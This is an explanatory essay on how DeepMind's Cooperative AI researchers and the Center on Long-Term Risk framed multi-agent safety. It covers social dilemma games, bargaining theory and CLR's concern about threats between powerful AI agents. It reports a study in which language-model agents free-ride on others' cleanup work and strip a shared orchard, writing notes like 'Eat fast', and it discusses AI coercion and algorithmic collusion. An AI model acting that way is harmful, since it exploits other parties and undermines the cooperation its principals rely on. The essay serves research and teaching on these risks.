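# Social dilemmas and bargaining failure: how DeepMind's cooperative AI researchers and the Center on Long-Term Risk framed multi-agent safety, 2017–2023

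## The two research groups and the games they start from

Multi-agent safety is the study of what can go wrong when AI systems acting for different people, companies or governments interact. It differs from intent alignment, the better-known problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its overseers want. Two systems can each serve their overseers faithfully and still harm both sides, much as two loyal lawyers can take a dispute to trial when a settlement would have cost both clients less.

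Two groups took up multi-agent safety separately between 2017 and 2023, from different starting points. At DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, researchers around Joel Leibo, Thore Graepel and Edward Hughes trained learning agents in small video-game worlds and recorded when the agents shared and when they fought. A small charity now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), with Jesse Clifton as its lead researcher, asked how very powerful AI systems might come to threaten or fight one another, and how their builders could prevent it. Clifton, Hughes and Leibo later co-authored *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025).

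### DeepMind and the Center on Long-Term Risk

The DeepMind work begins with *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), in which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had pairs of agents play a game about gathering apples and a game about hunting prey. They called these games sequential social dilemmas because cooperating and defecting in them are whole patterns of behaviour that an agent has to learn. Later that year, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, including Leibo and Graepel from the first paper, put a dozen agents in a shared orchard where apples stop growing back once the agents have picked an area bare.

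Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues named the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (December 2020). Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, including Leibo and Graepel. The lead author, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, was then at Oxford and moved to DeepMind soon afterwards. They left alignment largely outside the new field because they saw it as a "vertical" problem between a person and the machine that serves them, while Cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems among parties whose preferences all count.

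"DeepMind's position" is shorthand for the views in a series of papers with overlapping authors, not the doctrine of one department. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team. The paper's 27 authors include Hughes but not Leibo or Graepel. The team studied social dilemmas, but it also worked on computing equilibria and training simulated humanoids to work together.

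CLR is far smaller, and it came out of philanthropy. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, it began in July 2013 as a volunteer project with no expenses, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. Until 2020 it was called the Foundational Research Institute. It belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The foundation also raised money from professional poker players, worked on farm animal welfare, and launched a ballot initiative that more than doubled the city of Zurich's development aid.

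By the end of 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation had narrowed its mission to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. In its plans for 2020, it reported that it had moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, where it would have a team of six and a yearly budget of $994,000. It had also hired Clifton part-time while he finished a doctorate in statistics. He was the main author of its new research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020). The agenda set out a programme for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning systems that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

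The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity devoted to reducing suffering, explained its interest in bargaining theory in a preface to the agenda. It wrote that s-risks could arise from malevolence, accident or conflict, and that those arising from conflict seemed among the most important, tractable and neglected. Its staff worried most about threats by powerful AI agents.

The group renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk on 6 March 2020. It explained that the old name had seemed confusing and grandiose for so small a group, and announced Clifton as research director (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The organisation became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and its former parent ceased operations in 2025. The center still works on the subject. Its *About us* page describes two streams of research in 2026, one on the "personas" of AI models and the other on safe Pareto improvements,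 which are changes to how a game is played that are certain to leave every player at least as well off as before.

The two groups knew of each other early on. DeepMind staff were among the 21 researchers at a workshop that the foundation ran near San Francisco in May 2019, and Clifton's agenda cites Leibo's 2017 paper and a 2018 paper by Hughes as signs that machine learning researchers were taking an interest in cooperation. But the two programmes developed in parallel, as Dafoe and colleagues date the first draft of their paper to August 2019, four months before the agenda appeared. For 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to build a field around bargaining in artificial learners, using the same kind of multi-agent training that DeepMind had used since 2017.

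### Equilibrium, efficiency and learning

Both groups draw on the same few ideas from game theory, where a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Equilibria tend to be stable, but they may not be good for any of the players.

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no change could improve it for one player without making another worse off. This standard rules out waste but does not guarantee fairness, since an outcome in which one player takes everything can be Pareto-optimal.

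*Reinforcement learning* is a way of training an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever earns more reward over the long run. The 2017 DeepMind papers used a version called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and corrects that estimate after every step:

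Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The agent shifts its old estimate towards the reward it got plus the most future reward it now expects, discounted by γ. A neural network holds the estimates. Leibo and colleagues trained two such agents at once, each treating the other as part of the environment and not reasoning about what the other was learning. The rule doesn't reward cooperation itself, so the agents learn to cooperate only if cooperating brings them more reward.

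### Four small games

Much of the argument between the two framings can be shown in tables with four cells. One player picks a row and the other a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's. The numbers for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt come from Leibo and colleagues.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
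| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's public announcement of the work, gives the traditional story behind the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect does better by testifying whatever the other does, so both serve two years when they could have served one.

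| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. They crash if each holds out for the other to swerve.

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares alone. If each doubts that the other will help catch the stag, both hunt hares and get less than if they had cooperated.

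| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This last table comes from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), by Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, most of whom worked at or with CLR. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists on their preferred concert, they spend the evening apart.

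These four are among 144 games of this size, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain at least some common interest.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt are all *social dilemmas*: everyone does better if everyone cooperates, yet each player has a reason to defect. Leibo and colleagues and Clifton give this idea the same formal definition, which both take from a 2002 paper by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation R (reward) and the payoff for mutual defection P (punishment). A player who cooperates with a defector gets S (sucker), and a player who defects against a cooperator gets T (temptation). The game is a social dilemma if:

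- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R, a motive the authors call *greed*, or P > S, which they call *fear*.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. Mutual cooperation is better for a player than mutual defection (R > P) or being exploited (R > S), and 2R = 6 is more than T + S = 4. Players have both motives to defect, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). The same comparisons show that Chicken has greed without fear, and Stag Hunt has fear without greed.

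Clifton's agenda uses its own payoffs for Chicken, with 0 for mutual cooperation, −1 for backing down alone, 1 for holding out alone, and −10 for a crash. Strictly speaking, these don't meet the definition, because 2R and T + S are both 0. The size of the crash matters more. A crash leaves a player nine points worse off than backing down alone, compared with one point in DeepMind's table.

Chicken has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, and the payoffs determine how often they crash. With DeepMind's payoffs, each player holds out half the time, so they crash in one round out of four. With Clifton's, each holds out only a tenth of the time, so they crash in one round out of a hundred, but the crash is a disaster for both. This is close to what CLR feared from powerful AI, a rare but ruinous breakdown between players who are each behaving sensibly.

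### Agreeing to cooperate, and disagreeing about how

Bach or Stravinsky is a *bargaining problem*, which Stastny and colleagues define as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. It is not a social dilemma, because both players get nothing if their choices differ, so neither can gain by betraying the other.

The difference is clearest when two companies build their agents separately and then release them to deal with each other. Suppose the agents will face the Prisoner's Dilemma and both companies sincerely want them to cooperate. Each company still has to worry about exploitation, but both know that cooperation means the top-left cell. Now suppose the agents will face Bach or Stravinsky. If one company trains an agent that always goes to Bach and the other trains one that always goes to Stravinsky, the agents together earn zero,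 even though each company can truthfully say that its agent is playing its part in a cooperative outcome.

In the equilibrium where both players choose independently at random, each goes to their own favourite concert 60 per cent of the time, and they miss each other on 52 per cent of evenings. Each averages 1.2, which is worse than the 2 that either could have had by giving in. If they let a coin toss that both can see decide the concert, each would average 2.5. The coin toss works as a compromise because the payoff table is symmetric, and CLR's researchers went on to study asymmetric versions in which no compromise is so obvious.

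The two kinds of game overlap. Chicken satisfies the inequalities for a social dilemma, but it is also a bargaining problem, because the two equilibria in which neither player randomises, (4, 1) and (1, 4), are both Pareto-optimal and the players rank them in opposite order. Other researchers had pointed out the weakness of the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of cooperation before CLR did. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues credit Snidal with making the point in international relations in 1985, Binmore in evolutionary game theory in 1998 and McAdams in law in 2008. They complain that research on learning agents had mostly ignored it.

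### The main documents, 2017–2023

- **February 2017.** Leibo and colleagues introduce sequential social dilemmas.
- **2017.** Perolat and colleagues extend the approach to a dozen agents sharing a resource.
- **2018.** Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind alter agents' rewards so that unequal outcomes cost them something.
- **December 2019 to January 2020.** Clifton's research agenda appears, at first as a series of forum posts.
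- **April 2020.** Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the choice of which AI agent to deploy as itself a move in a game.
- **October 2020.** Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, design learning agents that maximise a shared measure of welfare and punish partners who deviate.
- **December 2020.** Dafoe and colleagues name the field of Cooperative AI.
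- **July 2021.** Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind release Melting Pot, a set of tests that pair trained agents with unfamiliar partners.
- **November 2021.** Stastny and colleagues publish their paper on normative disagreement, with Dafoe, by then at DeepMind, as a co-author.
- **September 2022.** Gemp and colleagues survey the work of DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team.
- **2023.** Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton publish a study of how players with private information can avoid conflict by making conditional commitments.

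The two papers from 2017 count as AI safety work only in hindsight. Both offered a model of social behaviour in which trained agents stood in for the self-interested individuals of economic theory. Leibo and colleagues took what they called a "descriptive view", asking what social effects emerge when every agent follows a given learning rule and leaving aside what an agent ought to do. Perolat and colleagues used the same label, and their real-world examples were fisheries, grazing pastures and irrigation systems. In its announcement, DeepMind mentioned the economy, traffic and the ecological health of the planet. Some of the press seems to have seen something more sinister, judging by New Equipment Digest's headline, *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*.

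## DeepMind's position: cooperation as a skill that agents learn

DeepMind's research grew out of the criticism that four-cell payoff tables, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, reduce cooperation to a single choice. A fishing crew that wants to spare a shared stock has to decide each day where to fish, how much to take and when to go home, and its restraint does little good unless it makes those decisions well.

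Leibo and colleagues named five features of real social dilemmas that the payoff table leaves out. The dilemmas unfold over time. "Cooperate" and "defect" describe a whole course of behaviour rather than a single move, and people can cooperate to different degrees. Each side can see some of what the other is starting to do and react before the other has finished. Everyone also has to act with incomplete information about the world and what the others are doing.

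Leibo and colleagues conceded that realism alone would not justify a more complex model. If it led to the same conclusions as the payoff table, Occam's razor would favour the table. Their case depends on showing that the same change in the players can have opposite effects in two games that reduce to the same table.

### How a game world becomes a payoff table

The formal definition of a sequential social dilemma starts from a Markov game, in which players act over many steps and their joint actions change the state of a shared world. Each player sees only part of that state. At every step both players act, a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives a reward. A payoff table is a Markov game with a single state that both players see in full.

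A player's policy, π, turns what the player observes into a choice of action. Once both players have a policy, each can expect a certain long-run payoff from a starting state s₀:

V(s₀) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the player's rewards at successive steps, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Leibo and colleagues normally set γ at 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

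The researcher next sorts policies into cooperators and defectors. Because cooperation comes in degrees, the researcher picks a measure of behaviour, α, such as aggressiveness, and sets two thresholds. A policy π counts as cooperative if α(π) is below the lower threshold and as defecting if it is above the upper one. If the thresholds were 0.1 and 0.3, a policy that scored 0.2 would be neither.

The researcher then takes a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, lets them play in every combination, and records the long-run payoffs. These give R, P, S and T, the four payoffs of a simple social dilemma, but for whole policies instead of single choices. Together they form the *empirical payoff matrix*, which is measured from play rather than assumed. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least some states, this matrix satisfies the inequalities that define a simple social dilemma.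 Suppose two peaceful players collect 30 apples each and two aggressive players 15 each, while in a mixed pair the aggressive player gets 40 and the peaceful one 10. Then R = 30, P = 15, S = 10 and T = 40, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The definition covers two players. Later researchers extended it to larger groups, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives a version that compares the average payoffs of cooperating and defecting policies as the number of cooperators changes. In either version, the same agents could look cooperative on one measure and not on another, so the researcher's choice of measure matters a lot.

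### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the game Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples. An apple is worth one point and grows back after a set number of frames. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. The shooter earns no points for this, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

Each agent learned by Q-learning, using its own neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Agents could see 15 squares ahead and ten to either side. Early in training they explored by choosing all their actions at random, and by the end they chose a tenth of their actions this way. Training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

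Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit. They measured aggression as the number of beam shots divided by the time both players were in the game. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly and time-outs were short, but became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or time-outs were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted, and when further learning changed the firing rate, the rate nearly always rose.

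A longer time-out encourages shooting because it gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. The paper calls the length of the time-out the "conflict cost", but it is a cost to the player who gets hit, so it does not deter the shooter.

To find out which dilemma the agents were in, the researchers treated policies trained in environments with plentiful apples and short time-outs as cooperators, and policies trained in the harshest environments as defectors. They matched these policies against each other, one episode at a time, until the average payoffs settled. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple, and fear from the danger of being removed. Two aggressive players still did better than a peaceful player facing an aggressive one, because they took turns removing each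 other and each got some time alone.

Researchers still use Gathering as a test, though not always as a dilemma between separate players. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model writes the agents' policies as code, and one program controls all four players, whereas the 2017 agents had no common controller. The paper points out that this makes cooperation a problem of joint optimisation rather than something self-interested players have to sustain.

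In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, gets a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are within that radius, on the premise that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers, while a lone wolf risks losing it. A wolf defects by hunting alone, not by attacking the other wolf.

The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the capture radius was wider. They learned two ways of doing this, neither of which was programmed. Sometimes they met first and then went after the prey as a pair, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other to arrive before closing in. Leibo and colleagues computed payoff matrices for Wolfpack and found all three classic dilemmas, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, depending on the settings.

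So both games contain the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a researcher who had only the tables would model them in the same way.

### The same change, opposite effects

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the environment the same and varied each agent's discount factor, the amount of past experience it stored to learn from, and the size of its neural network.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. This reverses the usual lesson about repeated games, where patience helps cooperation because a player who cheats now loses the other player's goodwill in later rounds. The researchers' explanation for Gathering is that tagging a rival brings a benefit only later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed, so an impatient agent never finds it worthwhile. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents stayed peaceful because there were already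 more apples than they could pick.

Agents defected less in both games when they stored a million steps of experience instead of 100,000. In Gathering, the larger store seems to have helped them dodge the beam more than aim it. In Wolfpack, it gave them more chances to learn to hunt as a pair.

Network size was the factor that affected the two games differently. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation was that a larger network helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is more complicated. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but hitting a moving rival with a beam takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple, while hunting together requires coordination.

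This is the strongest result in the paper. The four payoffs in a table cannot show that one behaviour is harder to learn than another, and here that difference determined whether the agents cooperated. Anyone modelling a real dilemma therefore has to ask whether cooperation is easier to learn than defection, as in Gathering, or harder, as in Wolfpack. However, the evidence comes from only two games and two network sizes, and the researchers inferred the difficulty of each behaviour from the games' structure instead of measuring it.

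The result also complicates the idea of cooperation as a skill. Agents needed skill to cooperate in Wolfpack, but in Gathering they needed it to be aggressive, and some of the peaceful agents may have been peaceful only because they had not learned to shoot accurately.

### A model of behaviour, with no advice for the agents

Most earlier work on learning in Markov games had looked for the best way for an agent to play. Leibo and colleagues instead set out to describe how learning agents behave. Q-learning has mathematical guarantees when the environment stays the same, but an agent whose partner is also learning faces an environment that keeps changing. The researchers argued that this instability, which engineers would regard as a defect, is an advantage in a descriptive study because people in real dilemmas also learn alongside others who are learning.

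The value of a descriptive model depends on how closely its learning rule resembles learning in the people or animals it represents. Leibo and colleagues supported their model by citing evidence that the brain makes similar predictions, and they noted that many scientists regard this class of algorithm as a leading theory of how animals form habits. They therefore limited their claim to any cooperation that arises from habit rather than deliberation. Psychologists have also linked human cooperation to trust, mood and concern for others, and the agents had no counterpart to these.

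In DeepMind's public announcement, Leibo and colleagues gave a bolder description of the trained agents, calling them an approximation to "homo economicus", the rational individual of economic theory. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because homo economicus works out how the other player will respond, while these agents repeat actions that were rewarded before.

Either way, researchers could use the model to test an intervention by changing the rules of a simulated world, letting the agents learn again, and observing the effect on the society as a whole. Leibo and colleagues suggested studying renewable resources this way and hoped the method would eventually inform policy. The orchard experiment applied the method to a renewable resource later in 2017.

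### From a modelling project to a field

By 2018, some DeepMind researchers had moved beyond description and were altering agents' rewards to make them cooperate more. Others later trained agents to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues suggested that putting agents together might also make them more inventive. They imagined a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The player need only line the edge with stones and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia. They hypothesized that competition and cooperation sometimes generate an endless supply of new problems in this way, a self-made curriculum that they called an "autocurriculum".

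*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published in December 2020, treated aggression in a population of agents, which had been a research finding in 2017, as a problem to solve. Dafoe and colleagues defined Cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They chose the name because it identifies a goal, which they wrote that labels such as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" do not. Dafoe's background in political science may have contributed to this focus on a goal, as may his post at the time at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI.

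The new field was also much broader than the 2017 work, in which agents dealt only with each other. It covered people who cooperate with the help of machines, such as translation software, and people who cooperate with machines directly. It also covered what Dafoe and colleagues called the planner's perspective, in which a planner changes the rules or institutions that a whole population lives under instead of making one agent better at getting along with others.

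Dafoe and colleagues began their case for a new field by arguing that AI research was biased towards games of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. AI's most famous successes against opponents, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came in such games, which are mathematically convenient but give the players nothing to cooperate about. To check whether this was a general pattern, they sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. When papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning cited multi-agent work, 10 to 15 per cent of the citations were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. They call the keywords a rough proxy, and pure conflict accounted for only a minority of these citations in every field.

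DeepMind's cooperative AI researchers also argued that work on cooperation should start early. Much cooperation depends on long-established conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. If companies deploy AI systems that cooperate badly with one another, society could get stuck with those systems' habits.

DeepMind's position rests on the idea that cooperation is a kind of intelligence. Dafoe and colleagues pointed to human history, in which people moved from narrow, fragile forms of cooperation to a general ability they can apply to problems ranging from family quarrels to arms control. They described themselves as especially impressed by deep learning and reinforcement learning, and accordingly asked for training environments in which success depends on cooperative abilities that agents can learn and researchers can measure.

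### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues divided cooperative ability into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrated the four with self-driving cars, because those problems were near-term, and with pandemic preparedness, because the stakes were high; Covid-19 had by then killed more than a million people.

| Capability | On the road | Before and during a pandemic |
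|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | Telling whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed the car | Knowing other governments well enough to agree on a fair enough division of the costs |
| **Communication** | Reading a police officer's wave, or warning the cars behind about debris | Reporting an outbreak, or the state of a health system, reliably |
| **Commitment** | Promising to cross another car's lane without staying in it | Keeping an agreement to share supplies once the crisis has begun |
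| **Institutions** | Setting congestion charges that make drivers as a whole better off | Building international bodies that coordinate the response |

A small game shows why the list includes understanding, which matters even when the players' interests don't conflict. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers choosing what to work on. One strongly prefers problem C. The other would be happy with either problem, as long as they work on it together, but doesn't know what the first one wants. With the payoffs in the paper, the second researcher should choose C only if the first is more than about 52 per cent likely to choose it. If the second guesses wrongly, both lose, and knowing the first one's preference would have prevented this.

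In Stag Hunt, knowing the payoffs is not enough for the hunters to coordinate, because hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. Talking helps, because a hunter who says "stag" and expects to be believed does best by hunting stag. Talking works less well in Chicken, where one driver can announce that they intend to go straight and the other can pretend not to have heard.

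Commitment helps in Chicken. If one driver can prove that they will not swerve, the other's best response is to swerve, and nobody crashes. But the driver who committed gets the better outcome, so both drivers have a reason to commit first.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the useful promise is to cooperate if and only if the other player does. If one player can make that promise binding, the other does best by cooperating too. Conditional promises are hard to construct, but Dafoe and colleagues give a real example from American politics, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each state that joins promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

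Players need institutions when they cannot manage these things alone. Institutions include informal norms as well as courts and constitutions. They can turn a single encounter into a series, so that a cheat has something to lose, or change the payoffs through fines and rewards. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is the harder and more important part of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues also place bargaining under institutions, as something that a good platform or protocol can support.

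More skill doesn't always mean more cooperation, and the paper gives two reasons why. If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so both will. That makes the ninth round effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Players who cannot follow the argument that far may keep cooperating. The second reason comes from experiments in which people who have to decide quickly sometimes contribute more to a common pot than those who have time to think.

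### What could go wrong with better cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues devoted a chapter to the harm their field might do. Cooperation benefits those who take part, sometimes at the expense of everyone else. Cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems of dark-web markets help criminals cooperate better. Firms that cooperate on prices are colluding against their customers, and some economists and lawyers worry that pricing algorithms could collude without the firms explicitly communicating.

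Agents can also use the same skills to coerce others. An agent that understands what others want also knows where they are vulnerable, and learning to detect lies teaches it something about how to lie convincingly. An agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats too.

It may not be possible to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to coerce and compete. Much human cooperation depends on punishment, and a legal contract works because each party agrees in advance to a penalty for breaking it. Competition between groups has probably been a major reason people learned to cooperate within them. If so, the best way to train cooperative agents might be to set teams of them against each other, which would also teach them to compete.

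Against these worries the authors set what they call the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". They claim that if cooperative skill improves a great deal, and for nearly everyone, the result will tend to be good on balance. They offer three arguments:

- The direct effect of cooperation is to make the cooperators better off, and any harm to outsiders is a side effect. When the skill is widespread, the direct benefits will plausibly outweigh the side effects.
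- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when all sides make them, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about as evenly matched as before. Gains in cooperative skill add up.
- Over the long run, larger and more inclusive groups have tended to do better than smaller, predatory ones, from single cells to many-celled organisms and from tribes to states.

The hypothesis depends heavily on the second argument, which is strongest where coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. Where coercion is destructive, the authors rely on deterrence, observing that nuclear weapons have made the leaders who hold them more careful and have not led to more destruction. The nuclear era is a short period from which to judge the risk of a rare disaster. The argument also assumes that all sides improve together, which is why the hypothesis includes the word "broad". The authors present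 the hypothesis as a baseline and list when it holds as an open problem for the field.

They also suggest looking for abilities that favour cooperation over coercion. A contract that needs everyone's consent seems safer than a commitment that one party can make alone, because nobody would consent to being threatened. Cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, may be similarly safe because an agent that gains nothing from listening can ignore it.

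### The *Nature* commentary and the language-model agents

In May 2021 Dafoe and five others took the argument to a wider scientific audience in *Nature* with *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel had worked with him on the 2020 paper; Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz were new. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already interact with billions of people but understand very little about them. As such systems spread to roads, markets and security, those that engage badly with people could do serious damage. They also predicted that AI systems would probably not pick up cooperative skill as a by-product of research on other abilities. Their research programme also gained the support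 of a $15 million foundation.

If the prediction were wrong, there would be much less need for a separate field. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who discussed the commentary in his personal *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with its goals but questioned its method. The commentary's authors favoured training many agents together by reinforcement learning to achieve cooperation between AI systems. Shah thought this plausible but not obvious, and suggested it might work better to train a large language model on text first and then tune it with human judgments to be cooperative.

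Language models have since become the usual basis for AI agents, and researchers have tested them in games descended from DeepMind's early ones. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Leibo co-wrote, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in two such games. In one, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. In the other, the orchard dies once the players have picked every apple. Five copies of the same model played together for five rounds and had to work out hidden rules as they went, such as which combination of tools cleans which kind of waste.

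The models were much better at finding the rules than at sharing the work. In the river game, nearly every team began with several cleaners and ended with fewer, as agents noticed that others would do the job. One wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In the orchard game, every team ate the last apple before the round ended. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the trees alive much longer than the others, but from the third round on, almost all of its agents had concluded that restraint didn't benefit them.

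Guo and colleagues also mixed five different models in one team. In the river game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while others nearly stopped. The team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the orchard, it gave up on conserving apples, and one note reads: "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

On the whole, these results favour the argument in the *Nature* article, since models with far more general ability than the agents of 2017 still ran into the same dilemmas. But the model that earned the most was also among the fairest, so some cooperative skill may come with general ability. The study covered only three sets of hidden rules per game, and its agents lacked most of what Dafoe and colleagues thought cooperation requires. They could watch each other and draw conclusions, but they could not talk, sign contracts or appoint someone to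 guard the trees.

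## CLR's position: conflict as failed bargaining between powerful agents

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) built its December 2019 research agenda around threats, which Dafoe and colleagues treated as a possible side effect of better cooperative skills. In the preface, CLR's staff wrote that threats "against altruistic values" by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering (the suffering in each possible future, weighted by how likely that future is). They wrote that threats had endangered civilisation during the Cold War, and thought that transformative AI could make the consequences worse.

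An AI system that was indifferent to people might kill them or take their resources, but it would have little reason to make them suffer unless it wanted to threaten someone. A threatener looks for what the other side most wants to prevent, and that may be suffering. In a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface, Rohin Shah, who later questioned the method of the *Nature* commentary, agreed that conflict and carried-out threats were the most plausible route to the worst s-risks. He thought the agenda made sense for people who put preventing suffering far above everything else, but that others would do better to work on keeping AI systems from being indifferent to people. He considered that failure more likely and easier to address with technical research.

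When the preface appeared, CLR was reconsidering its definition of an s-risk, which it later replaced. The original definition covered any event that would cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. One reader pointed out that this seemed to include a future in which humanity settles many planets and life on each is about as good as it is here. The new definition compares the suffering with the amount expected in the future, and counts only suffering that people can influence.

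Clifton wrote the agenda itself for a wider audience, and its argument doesn't require readers to rank suffering above other harms. It starts from the premise that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. Clifton also expected AI to change how well the parties can make credible commitments, alter themselves or build successors, and predict one another. People using narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in the same ways as independent AI systems.

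### Why rational parties fight

Clifton explained how capable agents could end up in a destructive fight by drawing on a political science account of why governments go to war, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because fighting is costly, two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war.

Fearon imagines two countries dividing $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each country (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose that country A would win with probability p, and that war would cost the two countries c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of what is at stake. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between

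p − c₁ and p + c₂.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two countries' costs of war, so if they can divide the stakes freely and don't enjoy gambling, there is always some deal that both prefer to war.

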